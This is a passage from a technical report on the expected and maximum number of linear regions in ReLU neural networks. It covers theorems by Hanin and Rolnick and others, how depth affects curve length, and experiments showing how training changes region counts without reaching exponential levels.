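Under He initialisation, the bound on G grows exponentially with the sum of 1/n over the hidden layers. This sum is about 0.09 for three layers of 32 neurons and 1.5 for twelve layers of 8. At fixed width, the bound therefore grows exponentially with depth, so the theorem gives a depth-independent limit only if the layers get wider as the network gets deeper. Hanin and Rolnick point out that networks with a large sum are numerically unstable and hard to start training anyway. The growth with depth disappears for networks with one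 or two inputs, because the proof then needs only the average of |∇h|², which He initialisation keeps equal in all layers.

The theorem allows the weights to depend on one another in complicated ways, so it can also apply to networks trained from a random start. But training could make G and B much larger, and Hanin and Rolnick did not prove that these constants stay bounded. They believed that G stays bounded in extremely wide networks, which behave much like linear models during training, but they had not checked every detail.

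### Zero and small biases

Many networks start with all biases at zero, and no finite B covers this case. Hanin and Rolnick prove separately that setting all of a network's biases to zero never increases its number of regions. Without biases, doubling an input doubles every pre-activation and changes no signs, so every region is a cone with its tip at the origin. Far enough out in each cone, the original biases are too small to change any sign, so the original network has a region with the same pattern there, and therefore has at least one region for every cone.

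The reduction is usually large. For 2 inputs and a single layer of 96 neurons, the boundaries are 96 lines through the origin, which make 192 regions instead of 4,657. Hanin and Rolnick argue informally that deep networks without biases should have at most about d × N^(d−1) regions, which is also 192 for 96 neurons and 2 inputs.

Multiplying all biases by the same positive number enlarges or shrinks the whole pattern of regions without changing how many there are. Smaller biases pack the bounded regions more tightly around the origin, so a limit on the number of regions per unit volume, such as Theorem 5, doesn't determine the total. In the experiments, the biases had a standard deviation of 0.001, and a picture of one plane through the origin shows cones almost everywhere outside a small central area.

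### The average for the example network

For the network with 2 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons, the theorem's limit is far from tight. The proof gives T = 32GB, and *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (Tseran and Montúfar, 2021) states this value explicitly for a generalisation of the theorem. The smallest square the theorem covers has sides of length 1/(2GB). Multiplying the limit per unit area by the area of this square gives (16 × 96)²/2 = 1,179,648 regions, whatever G and B are. For a square about eleven times as wide, the limit exceeds 148 million regions, a number that no setting of the weights can reach. The theorem therefore establishes how the average grows with N, but not its value.

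The value comes from a heuristic argument. Within one region of the preceding layers, a new neuron's boundary is a straight line perpendicular to the gradient of h. If the gradients have the same spread in every layer, a neuron in the third layer should cut up the plane about as much as a neuron in the first.

With He initialisation, the average of |∇h|² is 2 in every layer. A first-layer neuron with two inputs has two weights of variance 1, so its average is 2. A second-layer neuron adds up 32 first-layer gradients, each multiplied by a weight of variance 2/32, but on average half of the 32 neurons are off and contribute nothing. Its average is therefore 32 × ½ × 2/32 × 2 = 2, and the same calculation applies to the third layer. Hanin and Rolnick also treat the boundaries of neurons in the same layer as independent, which is approximately right for wide layers.

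By this argument, the expected total is close to the count for a shallow network with the same number of neurons, however many layers the network has. For this network, the shallow count is 4,657, or 4,608 by the approximation N^d/d!. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, networks of this shape had about 4,608 regions before training. In MNIST networks of several depths and widths, planes through the 784-dimensional input space also crossed about N²/2 regions before training. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* notes that shallow networks had slightly more regions than deep ones in some of these experiments.

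The folding construction guarantees that some weights give this network 44,182,609 regions, roughly 9,500 times the average. Such weights must be rare, because if more than one random network in 9,500 had that many regions, those networks alone would raise the average above 4,608.

A one-layer network has 4,657 regions for almost all weights, but the count for a three-layer network varies from one random draw of the weights to the next. Hanin and Rolnick suspected that depth affects the size of this variation more than it affects the average, but did not prove it.

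### Does depth make curves longer?

These results seemed to conflict with a 2016 report by Raghu and colleagues that the complexity of a random network's function grows exponentially with depth. They moved the input along a curve, such as an arc between two images, and measured the length of the curve that the network's outputs traced. If each layer makes the curve longer, the curve should cross more boundaries in later layers.

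Their theorem for ReLU networks assumes weights with variance σ²/n, where n is the layer width. As printed, it implies that each layer of a wide network multiplies the expected length of a curve by at least about σ. He initialisation corresponds to σ = √2, so ten layers would multiply the expected length by at least about 32.

Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, traced this conclusion to a missing 2 in the last step of the proof, and Raghu and colleagues confirmed the error in correspondence. The corrected factor is about σ/2 per layer. For He initialisation that is 0.71, so the lower bound shrinks with depth and doesn't imply growth.

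They also calculated the expected length itself. For a curve of length 1 it is approximately

C × √(d_out/d) × exp(−⅝ × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + ... + 1/n_L))

where d_out is the number of outputs, the n's are the widths of the hidden layers and C is a constant close to 1. If the numbers of inputs and outputs are equal, the curve becomes slightly shorter on average as depth increases. For ten hidden layers of 20 neurons, its expected length is about 0.7. Simulations with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 500 random networks of each shape closely matched the predictions.

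The reason is again the balance in He initialisation. Each layer switches off about half its neurons, and the factor of 2 in the weight variance compensates for the loss. A curve's length could still grow exponentially if each layer stretched it most in the direction that the next layer also stretches most, but independent random layers don't align in this way.

With larger weights, the length does grow exponentially with depth, because multiplying all weights and biases by c multiplies the length by c once for every layer. The number of regions needn't grow exponentially too. Multiplying only the weights by c gives the same regions as dividing the first layer's biases by c, the second layer's by c², and so on. Hanin and Rolnick conjectured that rescaling the biases this way roughly preserves the number of regions, and in their experiments with two inputs the number didn't depend strongly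 on the scale of the weights.

The exponential counts that Raghu and colleagues reported were for bounded activation functions, mainly tanh and hard tanh. Hard tanh leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips the rest to those limits. Its breakpoints stay at −1 and 1 however large the weights are, so a pre-activation that varies over a wider range crosses them more often. Raghu and colleagues' proof that the number of crossings is proportional to the length of the curve applies to hard tanh networks whose neurons nearly always output −1 or 1, as happens with large weights. These findings are compatible with the average for ReLU networks at the usual scale.

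Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2022), in *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, relate curve length to the number of regions for piecewise linear activation functions in general. The number of breakpoints a layer adds to a curve is at most the curve's length as it enters the layer multiplied by the density of breakpoints the layer creates along it. If every layer preserves length, each adds about the same number of breakpoints, and the total grows linearly with depth. If every layer doubles the length, the limit on new breakpoints also doubles with each layer, so the total can grow exponentially.

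### Other activations and architectures

Under assumptions of this kind, Goujon and colleagues prove that the expected number of regions per unit length of a path is at most proportional to the product of the depth, the width and the number of linear pieces in the activation function. Doubling the depth therefore raises this bound no more than doubling the width does. Their explanation is that a network that already has many regions maps each of them to a smaller set, which is less likely to meet the boundaries of the next layer.

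They illustrate this with a random network that uses the absolute value as its activation function, so that every neuron folds its input. Over nine layers, the number of regions seemed to level off instead of multiplying. But they identified the regions by evaluating the network on a very fine grid, so they may have missed some of the smallest ones in the later layers.

Tseran and Montúfar extended both 2019 theorems to maxout networks, in which each neuron outputs the largest of K linear functions. The expected number of regions again grows at most like N^d, where N is the number of neurons. Their upper bound also grows like K^(3d), which is probably too fast, since the expected number of regions for a single neuron with independent normal weights and biases grows only like the logarithm of K. In simulations with two inputs and K = 2, the counts grew like N²/2, and the number of neurons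 mattered more than the number of layers. For some distributions with large K, deeper networks had fewer regions.

Tseran and Montúfar also considered networks that sort inputs into two classes. The border between the classes consists of flat pieces, and the expected number of pieces grows at most like N^(d−1). With two inputs, the expected number of straight segments in the border grows at most in proportion to N, while the plane has about N²/2 regions. A corresponding result holds for ReLU networks.

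For almost all weights, a maxout network has at least as many linear regions as the shallow count for its first layer. Deep ReLU networks have no such guarantee, because if all the weights and biases feeding the last hidden layer are negative, that layer outputs zero everywhere and the whole input space is one linear region. The probability of this is positive, but tiny in all but very small networks.

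Convolutional networks reuse the same weights at different positions in an image, so the proof for independent weights doesn't cover them. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact formula for the number of regions in a single convolutional layer. As with an ordinary layer, almost all weights give the same number of regions, so the average equals the maximum. Sharing weights lowers that number because it puts the hyperplanes in special positions. For example, a layer with three inputs in a row and eight filters that each cover two neighbouring inputs has 16 neurons and 585 regions, while 16 neurons with independent weights would give 697.

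For deeper convolutional networks, Xiong and colleagues derived limits on the maximum number of regions but did not determine the average. Their simulations allow a rough comparison with the shallow count. They used two billion random points to sample the regions of small two-layer networks with four inputs and He initialisation. The largest network, with 22 neurons, had at least 4,822 regions, compared with a shallow count of 9,109 and an upper limit of 819,115 on the maximum. The smallest, with 8 neurons, had at least 170 regions, slightly more than its shallow count of 163. The true numbers may be higher, but these counts do not suggest that the average approaches the upper limits.

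### An exact average for one input

The 2019 theorems bound the average but don't give its exact value. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner, 2025) calculates it for networks with one input, one output, He initialisation and random nonzero biases. As all the layers become infinitely wide, the expected number of linear regions is N + 1 to leading order, where N is the number of neurons. For 96 neurons in three layers of 32, the formula gives 97 regions, compared with a maximum of 35,937.

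In this limit, the pre-activations of a neuron at two inputs x and x + ε follow a joint normal distribution. The calculation tracks their correlation from layer to layer. The correlation determines the probability that the two values have opposite signs, which means that the neuron has switched somewhere between the inputs. Adding these probabilities over many short steps gives the expected number of times that a neuron in layer ℓ switches between inputs A and B,

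(1/π) × [arctan(√2 B/(σ√ℓ)) − arctan(√2 A/(σ√ℓ))]

where σ is now the standard deviation of the biases. Over the whole line this equals 1, whichever layer the neuron is in. A switch could fail to affect the output if every neuron in the next layer is off at that point, but the probability of this vanishes as the layers become wider.

The formula confirms that every layer contributes equally to the total, but the contributions vary from place to place. Half of the switching points in layer ℓ lie within σ√(ℓ/2) of zero, which is σ for the second layer and 2σ for the eighth. Later layers' switching points spread more widely because each layer adds its own random biases. A deep network therefore has fewer regions per unit length close to zero, and more further out, than a one-layer network with the same number of neurons and the same spread of biases. Kogan and colleagues leave networks with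 several inputs, and the spread of the count around its average, to future work.

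## What training does to the number of regions (2019 to 2026)

Training changes a network's random starting weights in many small steps, each of which slightly reduces the error on a batch of training examples. Hanin and Rolnick did not prove that the constants in their 2019 theorem stay bounded during training, so they and others trained networks and counted the regions.

The results depend partly on where the researchers counted. In a one-layer network with generic weights, training can't change the number of regions in the whole input space, but it can move boundaries into or out of part of that space. Suppose a network has 2 inputs and one layer of 96 neurons, only 48 of its 96 boundary lines initially enter a square around the data, and any two lines that enter the square also cross inside it. The square then contains 1 + 48 + 1,128 = 1,177 regions. If training moves the other 48 lines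 into the square, it contains 4,657 regions, about four times as many, while the total for the whole input space stays at 4,657.

### Handwritten digits

Hanin and Rolnick first followed the number of regions during training on MNIST, along lines through the 784-dimensional input space. They trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, for 20 epochs (passes through the training images) at a learning rate (step size) of 0.001. All their networks classified 95% to 98% of the test images correctly. In each of six runs, they counted regions along 100 lines. The average started close to N, fell slightly early in training, and then rose again, staying within a small constant factor of N throughout.

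Hanin and Rolnick's second paper repeats the experiment with planes. For each of ten runs, they counted all regions in five infinite planes, each through the origin and two random training images. The average count again dipped slightly from its starting value of about N²/2 and then recovered. It did not grow exponentially for any architecture.

The distance from an input to the nearest boundary first grew quickly as the number of regions fell, then shrank more slowly as the number rose. Its average stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N. Hanin and Rolnick speculated that the network might first learn general patterns, which need only a few large regions, and then memorise individual images, which requires smaller ones.

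Serra and colleagues had already counted the regions of trained MNIST networks in the full input space, with pixel values limited to between 0 and 1. They wrote each network as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron has a variable that is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and a solver lists every combination that some allowed input can produce. They divided 22 neurons between two hidden layers in every possible way and trained ten networks for each division. The counts followed a pattern similar to their upper bound, which falls when neurons move from the first layer to the second. The slowest division took about 450,000 times as long to count as the fastest.

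These counts reveal little about the effect of training, because Serra and colleagues didn't count the regions of the same networks before training. They also can't show an advantage of depth, because the networks have far more inputs than neurons.

The training method also affects the number and arrangement of regions. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, compared plain training on MNIST with training that added batch normalisation or dropout, two common techniques. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's pre-activations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over a batch of examples. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step. In networks with three layers of 20 neurons, both techniques produced many more regions than plain training in a two-dimensional slice near the data. With batch normalisation,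 the regions were fairly uniform in size. With dropout, many boundaries ran in similar directions and gathered near the borders between the digit classes.

Zhang and Wu show these slices as pictures and don't give totals. The difference could come from boundaries that moved into the pictured area. Batch normalisation would move them there, since a neuron whose pre-activation averages zero over a batch is on for some examples and off for others, so its boundary has to pass between them. The network can partly undo this through batch normalisation's learned shift. In larger networks, with three layers of 1,024 neurons, batch normalisation also gave the narrowest regions, as measured by the largest sphere that fits inside a region. These networks' test accuracy was between 97.5% and 98.3% for all three methods, so networks can perform almost equally well with quite different regions.

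### Tasks that reward more regions

A network trained on MNIST may keep its region count low because the task is easy. Hanin and Rolnick therefore looked for tasks on which a network would benefit from having many regions, such as memorising random labels. If neighbouring points have unrelated labels, the network's output has to go up and down many times, which takes many linear pieces.

Hanin and Rolnick first replaced a fraction of the MNIST labels with random ones and trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Because these networks had 784 inputs, they counted regions along lines, where the expected number is about 96. They averaged the results over 100 lines and 40 training runs. Networks that had to memorise more random labels ended with slightly more regions, but the count always stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value.

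For the second task they used the example network, with 2 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. They drew random points in the plane, randomly gave each one of two labels, and trained the network for 2,000 epochs. Here they could count the regions in the input plane itself. The count started at about 4,608 and rose during training, by more when there were more points to memorise. With the largest set of points, the network essentially failed to learn, and Hanin and Rolnick thought this might be because it had too little capacity.

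They also checked whether a different training setup would produce many more regions. With 5,000 random points, none of the learning rates they tried raised the count above a small multiple of 4,608. A rate of 0.001 gave the most regions, while 0.01 was too large and learning failed. The scale of the starting weights had little effect on the count before or during training. At the same accuracy, networks with larger starting weights had more regions, but a badly chosen scale kept the network from reaching high accuracy.

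The memorisation experiments are stronger evidence than the MNIST ones. This architecture can have over 44 million regions, and having more regions would help it memorise the data, but the count stayed within a small factor of the count for a shallow network.

### Trained networks counted in full

Gaines and Bi counted regions over the whole input space of trained networks with 2 to 5 inputs. They trained five networks of each shape, each on a new dataset, to tell apart three clusters of points drawn from normal distributions. Listing every region took up to twelve hours on 32 processors for the largest networks.

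For networks with 4 inputs and layers of 16 neurons, the average count was 2,517 with one layer, 42,243 with two, about 223,000 with three and about 624,000 with four. Gaines and Bi describe the growth in their results as exponential in the number of layers. However, exponential growth would multiply the count by about the same factor for each added layer, and here the factors are 17, 5 and 3. The numbers are much closer to the shallow count, which grows roughly like N⁴ when there are 4 inputs:

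| Hidden layers (4 inputs) | Shallow count | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 16 | 41,449 | 42,243 |
| 3 of 16 | 213,053 | 223,000 |
| 4 of 16 | 679,121 | 624,000 |

Gaines and Bi don't make this comparison themselves. It is this report's own arithmetic, as are the ratios below, which divide their average count by the shallow count for the same number of neurons:

| Hidden layers | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 4 inputs | 5 inputs |
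|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 16 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| 3 of 16 | 0.97 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| 4 of 16 | 1.02 | 1.26 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

For layers of 16 neurons, the ratio is between 0.61 and 1.26. The maximum number of regions is far larger than the trained average. For a network with 4 inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, the original folding construction produces about 4.2 × 10¹⁰ regions, and the improved version by Serra and colleagues produces 6.1 × 10¹¹, about a million times the trained average.

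Very narrow networks fall well short of the shallow count. Networks with 4 inputs and four layers of 4 neurons averaged 448 regions, against a shallow count of 2,517. The bottleneck effect is strong in such small layers and can prevent a network from exceeding the shallow count at all. For 4 inputs and two layers of 4 neurons, the upper bound by Serra and colleagues is 163, which equals the shallow count, and the trained networks averaged 73. The argument that every layer contributes equally also assumes wide layers, so it is unlikely to hold for layers of 4 neurons.

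The shallow count is a good prediction for these networks, but training had little chance to change their region counts. Gaines and Bi trained them for only ten epochs on an easy task, using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and don't report counts from before training, so the ratios may mostly reflect the random starting weights. The ratios still confirm, over the whole input space and for more than two inputs, that ordinary training doesn't bring a network close to the folded count.

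### When there are too many random labels

*Expressivity Saturation* describes training the example network on random labels for much longer, up to 50,000 epochs, using Adam with batches of 32 points. The counts are exact but cover only the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, which is one reason they start at about 1,151 instead of 4,608. The scale of the starting biases also matters, because it determines how many of the plane's regions fall inside the square.

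The table shows the average number of regions in the square over five runs:

| Random points | Start | Epoch 10 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 938 | 1,784 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 949 | 2,730 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,030 | 2,233 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 824 | 1,360 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 796 | 97 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 838 | 44 | 41 |

After ten epochs the count was below its starting value in every row, as in the MNIST experiments. Random labels have no general pattern, so this result weakens the idea that the dip occurs because a network learns general patterns first. A network might still begin by fitting a coarse chance imbalance in the labels, but the dip is not specific to meaningful data.

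With 500 points, the count then rose to a peak of 4,341, 3.8 times its starting value. Part of this growth may come from boundaries that entered the square from outside, as in the example at the start of this section. Hanin and Rolnick's results suggest that the total number of regions can also grow, but the counts in the square don't show how much each effect contributed.

With 10,000 points, the count fell to 41 within 100 epochs and never recovered. Each neuron that switches between on and off inside the square adds at least one region, so a network with 41 regions can have at most 40 such neurons. The other 56 or more were either on throughout the square or off throughout it. The plotted networks also failed to form a useful border between the two classes.

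The paper calls this decline expressivity saturation. It doesn't happen when the network can learn the data. On two interleaved half-moons, a standard test problem with 1,000 points in two classes, the count in the square rose from 1,151 to 1,725 over 100 epochs. On another set of 1,000 points, with five classes arranged in rings, it rose from 1,154 to 2,505. Networks with three layers of 16 or 64 neurons also gained regions on both problems, ending with 1.7 to 2.3 times as many as they started with.

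With three inputs, the decline was milder. The networks had to memorise between 10,000 and 100,000 random points in a cube, and training lasted 100 epochs:

| Random points | 3 layers of 16 | 3 layers of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 868 | 12,657 |
| 10,000 | 1,281 | 12,209 |
| 30,000 | 1,160 | 11,879 |
| 50,000 | 965 | 8,579 |
| 70,000 | 695 | 7,658 |
| 100,000 | 608 | 6,163 |

The larger network lost regions in every case, while the smaller one gained some with up to 50,000 points. If networks lost regions only because they were too small for their task, the larger network should have kept more of its regions. But 100 epochs may be too few to judge, because with 10,000 points the larger network's count had dropped to 9,906 by epoch 30 and was still rising when training ended.

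The reported variation between runs is surprisingly small. The starting count for the two-input network has a standard deviation of at most 3 over five runs. Different random weights in a three-layer network should give a wider spread. In Gaines and Bi's experiments with two inputs and three layers of 16 neurons, the standard deviation was 57 for an average of 1,141, although that was after training on different datasets. The runs in *Expressivity Saturation* may have started from almost the same weights. If so, the small spreads don't show how much the results depend on the starting weights.

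### Limited capacity or failed optimisation

The collapse could mean that the network lacks the capacity for the task, or that suitable weights exist but gradient descent fails to find them. Capacity probably plays some part. The example network has roughly 2,250 parameters for 10,000 random labels, or more than four labels per parameter. The points are also close together. If they are uniformly distributed, the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is about 0.01, compared with 0.045 for 500 points, and about half of these neighbours have the opposite label.

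That would explain low accuracy but not the loss of regions. The same architecture had over 4,000 regions in the same square after training on 500 points, so nothing forces the number to fall from its initial 1,151.

A plausible explanation is that the networks were trained with cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. When a network can't separate neighbouring points with opposite labels, it gets a lower loss by giving both labels a probability near one half than by confidently choosing one. A nearly constant output needs very few regions. Once a neuron is off for all the training points, its weights receive no gradient, so it stays off unless changes in earlier layers switch it on again. This would explain both the fall in the number of regions and the difficulty of recovering them, but *Expressivity Saturation* doesn't test it.

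The length of training isn't the cause. A larger dataset means more weight updates per epoch. With 10,000 points and batches of 32, the first 100 epochs contain about 31,000 updates. With 500 points, that many updates take about 2,000 epochs, and by then the network had roughly 3,000 regions and was still gaining more.

The same architecture trained on the same task can end up with very different numbers of regions depending on the optimiser. With 5,000 points, the network had 452 regions after 10,000 epochs with Adam and 962 with SGD. Xavier initialisation, a different scheme for setting the starting weights, gave 579. The paper places all three networks in the "collapsed regime", but the SGD count was only about a sixth lower than the usual starting value of 1,151. The comparison doesn't show whether SGD fitted the labels any better.

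Hanin and Rolnick's results also suggest that optimisation matters. They trained the same architecture on 5,000 random points with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, and the number of regions grew modestly from about 4,608. In *Expressivity Saturation*, the count for 5,000 points fell as low as 74. The two experiments used different batch sizes (128 and 32), counted regions over different areas (the plane and the square), and may have started from different weights. Even so, 5,000 random labels evidently don't always make the number of regions collapse in this architecture. When Hanin and Rolnick raised the learning rate to 0.01, learning failed in their experiment too.

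The number of regions also collapsed in larger networks. A further experiment used networks with a residual connection, which adds the first layer's output to the third layer's output. With 10,000 points, these networks ended with 48 regions for layers of 16 neurons, 115 for layers of 32 and 98 for layers of 64. The widest network has about 8,600 parameters, nearly four times as many as the one with layers of 32, but it kept no more regions, which suggests that capacity alone does not determine how many remain.

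The evidence therefore suggests that optimisation begins to fail when the task approaches or exceeds what the network can fit, not that harder tasks generally produce fewer regions. In this experiment, harder tasks produced more regions up to 500 points, and Hanin and Rolnick found the same until learning failed.

These results also don't imply that better optimisation would lead to exponential counts. When these networks learned their task, the number of regions stayed within the same order of magnitude. The largest increase with a published figure is a factor of 3.8, for 500 random points, and part of it may come from boundaries moving into the square. Reaching the folded count would require a factor of more than 9,000. Training can reduce the count by a much larger factor than 3.8, as when it fell from 1,152 regions to 41.

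## Why gradient descent does not reach the exponential counts (2018 to 2026)

The trained networks in the previous section never came close to the exponential counts, although weights that produce such counts exist. One possible reason is that these weights have to be very precise. Other possible reasons are that training leaves the boundaries roughly where they started or reduces the number of pieces. Researchers have tested these ideas mostly on networks with one input, whose regions are intervals. A point where the slope of the output changes is called a kink or a knot.

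### How precise the weights have to be

According to the level-crossing argument for random networks, a neuron switches many times only if its pre-activation is steep or its bias is in exactly the right place. Hanin and Rolnick added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of Telgarsky's sawtooth network to test how well it tolerates errors. Their plot shows that the resulting function is far simpler, but they don't give its number of regions.

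The damage is large because each fold multiplies the errors of the previous one. In the three-fold network described earlier, the first tooth returns to 0 at x = 1 because 2a₁ and 4b₁ both equal 2 there. If the weight from x to b₁ is 0.9 instead of 1, then b₁ is 0.4 instead of 0.5 at x = 1, and the tooth ends at 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. The second fold doubles this to 0.8. In the original network, the second fold's output drops below ½ near the right end, which switches off the neuron b₃. Now it drops only to 0.8, so b₃ stays on.

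If every weight and bias has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, rather than just one weight being wrong, the end of the first tooth has a standard deviation of about 0.65. The next neuron's threshold is only ½ away, so missed crossings are common from the start.

Keeping every piece requires extreme precision. With twenty folds, the network loses some of its 1,048,576 pieces if the first tooth is too low by more than 1/524,288. But the count still grows exponentially with much larger errors. If every fold is 10% too low, with weights of 1.8 and −3.6 instead of 2 and −4, each fold multiplies the count by about 1.8 instead of 2. Ten folds then make 628 pieces instead of 1,024, and twenty make about 227,000. The growth stops only when the weights fall to 1 and −2. The first tooth then peaks at ½, the next fold's second neuron never turns on, and the output has two pieces however deep the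 network is.

Exponential growth depends mainly on every layer stretching its input enough. Layers with He initialisation roughly preserve the length of a curve, so they don't stretch their input enough.

This explains why random weights give low counts, but it only partly explains why training doesn't raise them. Unlike random noise, gradient descent can correct an error when doing so reduces the loss. But the gradient carries no direct information about the number of pieces, as Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2025) point out in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*. They plot the neurons of a network with ordinary random weights. In its first two layers, no pre-activation crosses zero anywhere in the input interval, so these layers create no pieces. An infinitesimal change to the weights wouldn't produce a crossing either. Gradient descent can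 still move existing kinks and may create new ones, but only as a side effect of reducing the loss.

### Boundaries that barely move

In a one-hidden-layer network with one input, each neuron contributes c × ReLU(ax − b) to the output and has its kink at x = b/a. A gradient step changes a and b in proportion to c, and changes c in proportion to ReLU(ax − b). If c is small and a and b are large, c changes quickly while the kink hardly moves.

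The starting weights determine how far the kinks can travel. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019) proves that c² − a² − b² stays constant for every neuron when the training steps are infinitely small. This is because multiplying a and b by a positive factor and dividing c by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. If the constant is very negative, the network learns almost entirely by adjusting c, which researchers call lazy training or the kernel regime. If it is very positive, the kinks move and the network is in the active regime.

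In the lazy regime, the network's output bends a little at each of its many fixed kinks. If the starting biases are uniformly distributed, the output approaches a cubic spline, a smooth curve through the training points, as the network gets wider. In the active regime, kinks move towards training inputs where the error is large and differs in sign from the errors nearby, and the output becomes a chain of straight segments. Williams and colleagues fitted networks to a sine curve for 10,000 epochs with different values of the constant. At larger values, clusters of kinks formed at the training inputs.

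A lazy network keeps roughly the number of pieces it started with, which for ordinary random weights is close to the shallow count. But laziness can't be the main explanation for the random-label results in the previous section. The count there nearly quadrupled with 500 points and fell sharply with 10,000, so the boundaries must have moved a long way. Williams and colleagues also note that large networks in practice end up with weights far from their starting values.

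### Kinks that merge

In the cases researchers have been able to analyse, kinks that are free to move gather in a few places, although training could in principle spread them out and make more use of them.

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, trained a network with 200 hidden neurons on five points, with inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and targets 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The network had enough neurons to produce a very irregular curve. With small starting weights, it usually connected the points with straight lines. With larger starting weights, the same network produced a more complicated curve between the points.

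They explain this with an idealised model of a one-hidden-layer network in which the starting weights and the learning rate are infinitesimally small. While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero and the loss hardly changes. During this phase, the direction a neuron's weights move in depends only on which training inputs activate it and on the sign of its output weight. Neurons that match on both turn towards the same direction, so their kinks line up. The weights become large enough to reduce the loss only after this.

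In this model, training on a given dataset can produce only finitely many final functions, however wide the network is. For K training inputs on a line, each of these functions has at most 2K + 1 kinks. Five inputs therefore allow at most 11 kinks, although a network with 200 neurons could produce 200.

Maennel and colleagues acknowledge that the idealisation is too strict in one respect. If all the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and all the targets are positive, the neurons converge on a single direction, and the network can represent only what one neuron could, which is usually not enough to fit the data. With small but finite starting weights, some neurons haven't aligned by the time the loss begins to fall, and they can add the missing kinks later.

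For classification, one bound on the number of regions does not require small starting weights. *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Safran, Vardi and Lee, 2022) considers points on a line whose labels, +1 or −1, change at most r times from left to right. It assumes a one-hidden-layer network, a logistic or exponential loss and infinitely small training steps. Once the average loss falls below 1/n, where n is the number of training points, the network classifies every point correctly. The weights then keep growing, but their proportions converge to those of a network with at most 32r + 67 linear regions. Any network that classifies the points correctly needs about r regions.

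The proof relies on an earlier theorem about the limit of training. In that limit, each neuron's weights satisfy

a = c × Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ and b = −c × Σ λᵢyᵢ

where xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ is its label and λᵢ is a number that is positive only for some of the points closest to being misclassified. The sums run over the inputs that turn the neuron on. The kink is at b/a, so c cancels. Two neurons that are on for the same training inputs therefore have their kinks in the same place. (An input lying exactly on a kink needs separate treatment.) The rest of the proof shows that a stretch of points with the same label can contain only a limited number of different kinks.

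Safran and colleagues say that the constants 32 and 67 could be lowered. Even with these constants, the limit is far below the number of neurons that the full theorem requires to guarantee that training reaches a low enough loss. For inputs between −1 and 1, ten label changes, a shortest same-label interval of 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, the required width is about 520,000 neurons, but the final function has at most 387 linear regions. The guarantee also requires much larger starting weights in the hidden layer than engineers normally use. These weights keep the kinks nearly still until the network has fitted the data, so training begins in the lazy regime and the merging happens later.

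A third result concerns regression, where the network has to match numbers instead of labels. Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021), in *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks*, study stochastic gradient descent with a little noise added to each step and a penalty on large weights and biases. They let the number of neurons go to infinity and then, after training has converged, let the noise shrink to zero. The resulting function has at most three kinks between two neighbouring training inputs, and if there are three, two of them are at the inputs. The number of training examples therefore limits the total number of kinks, however many neurons the network has.

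The limit function can be more complex than the data require. In one experiment by Shevchenko and colleagues, a trained network with 1,000 neurons had two kinks when one would have been enough to fit the data. They also found kinks between training inputs, while other analyses had placed them only at the inputs.

These theorems are consistent with the shallow count, which gives N + 1 regions on a line for almost all weights, before and after training. The weights that training approaches in the limit are among the exceptions, for which several kinks coincide. At any finite time the kinks may still be slightly apart, so an exact count includes every tiny interval between them, even though the function looks as if it had only a few pieces.

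The theorems also can't directly explain why deep networks miss the exponential counts, because the maximum for a one-hidden-layer network with one input isn't exponential. They show that the number of distinct kinks can depend on the data, through K, r or the number of training examples, and that extra neurons don't necessarily add kinks. This fits the random-label experiments, in which more points led to more regions as long as the network could learn them. Maennel and colleagues report that deep networks also joined the five points with straight lines, but they analyse only a single hidden layer. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, call the movement of linear regions during training a major open problem, even for shallow networks.

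### Fitting a known number of pieces

If the data determine how many pieces a network uses, a target with more pieces should produce a network with more pieces. *Expressivity Saturation* describes a direct test of this on networks with one input. The targets were piecewise linear functions on [0, 1] with 4 to 32 pieces. The networks had three hidden layers of equal width, from 2 to 64 neurons each, with three runs for each combination of target and width. A run succeeded if its largest error on a dense grid was at most 0.02.

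The necessary minimum in the table follows from the upper bound on the number of pieces a three-layer network can make. The next column gives a number of neurons that always suffices in a single layer, with one for each kink and one to set the initial slope. The last column gives the smallest network for which at least two of the three runs succeeded, and in each of these cases all three did.

| Pieces in the target | Necessary minimum | Enough in one layer | Needed in practice |
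|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 108 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 150 |
| 12 | 4 | 12 | 138 |
| 16 | 5 | 16 | 144 |
| 24 | 6 | 24 | no success with up to 192 |
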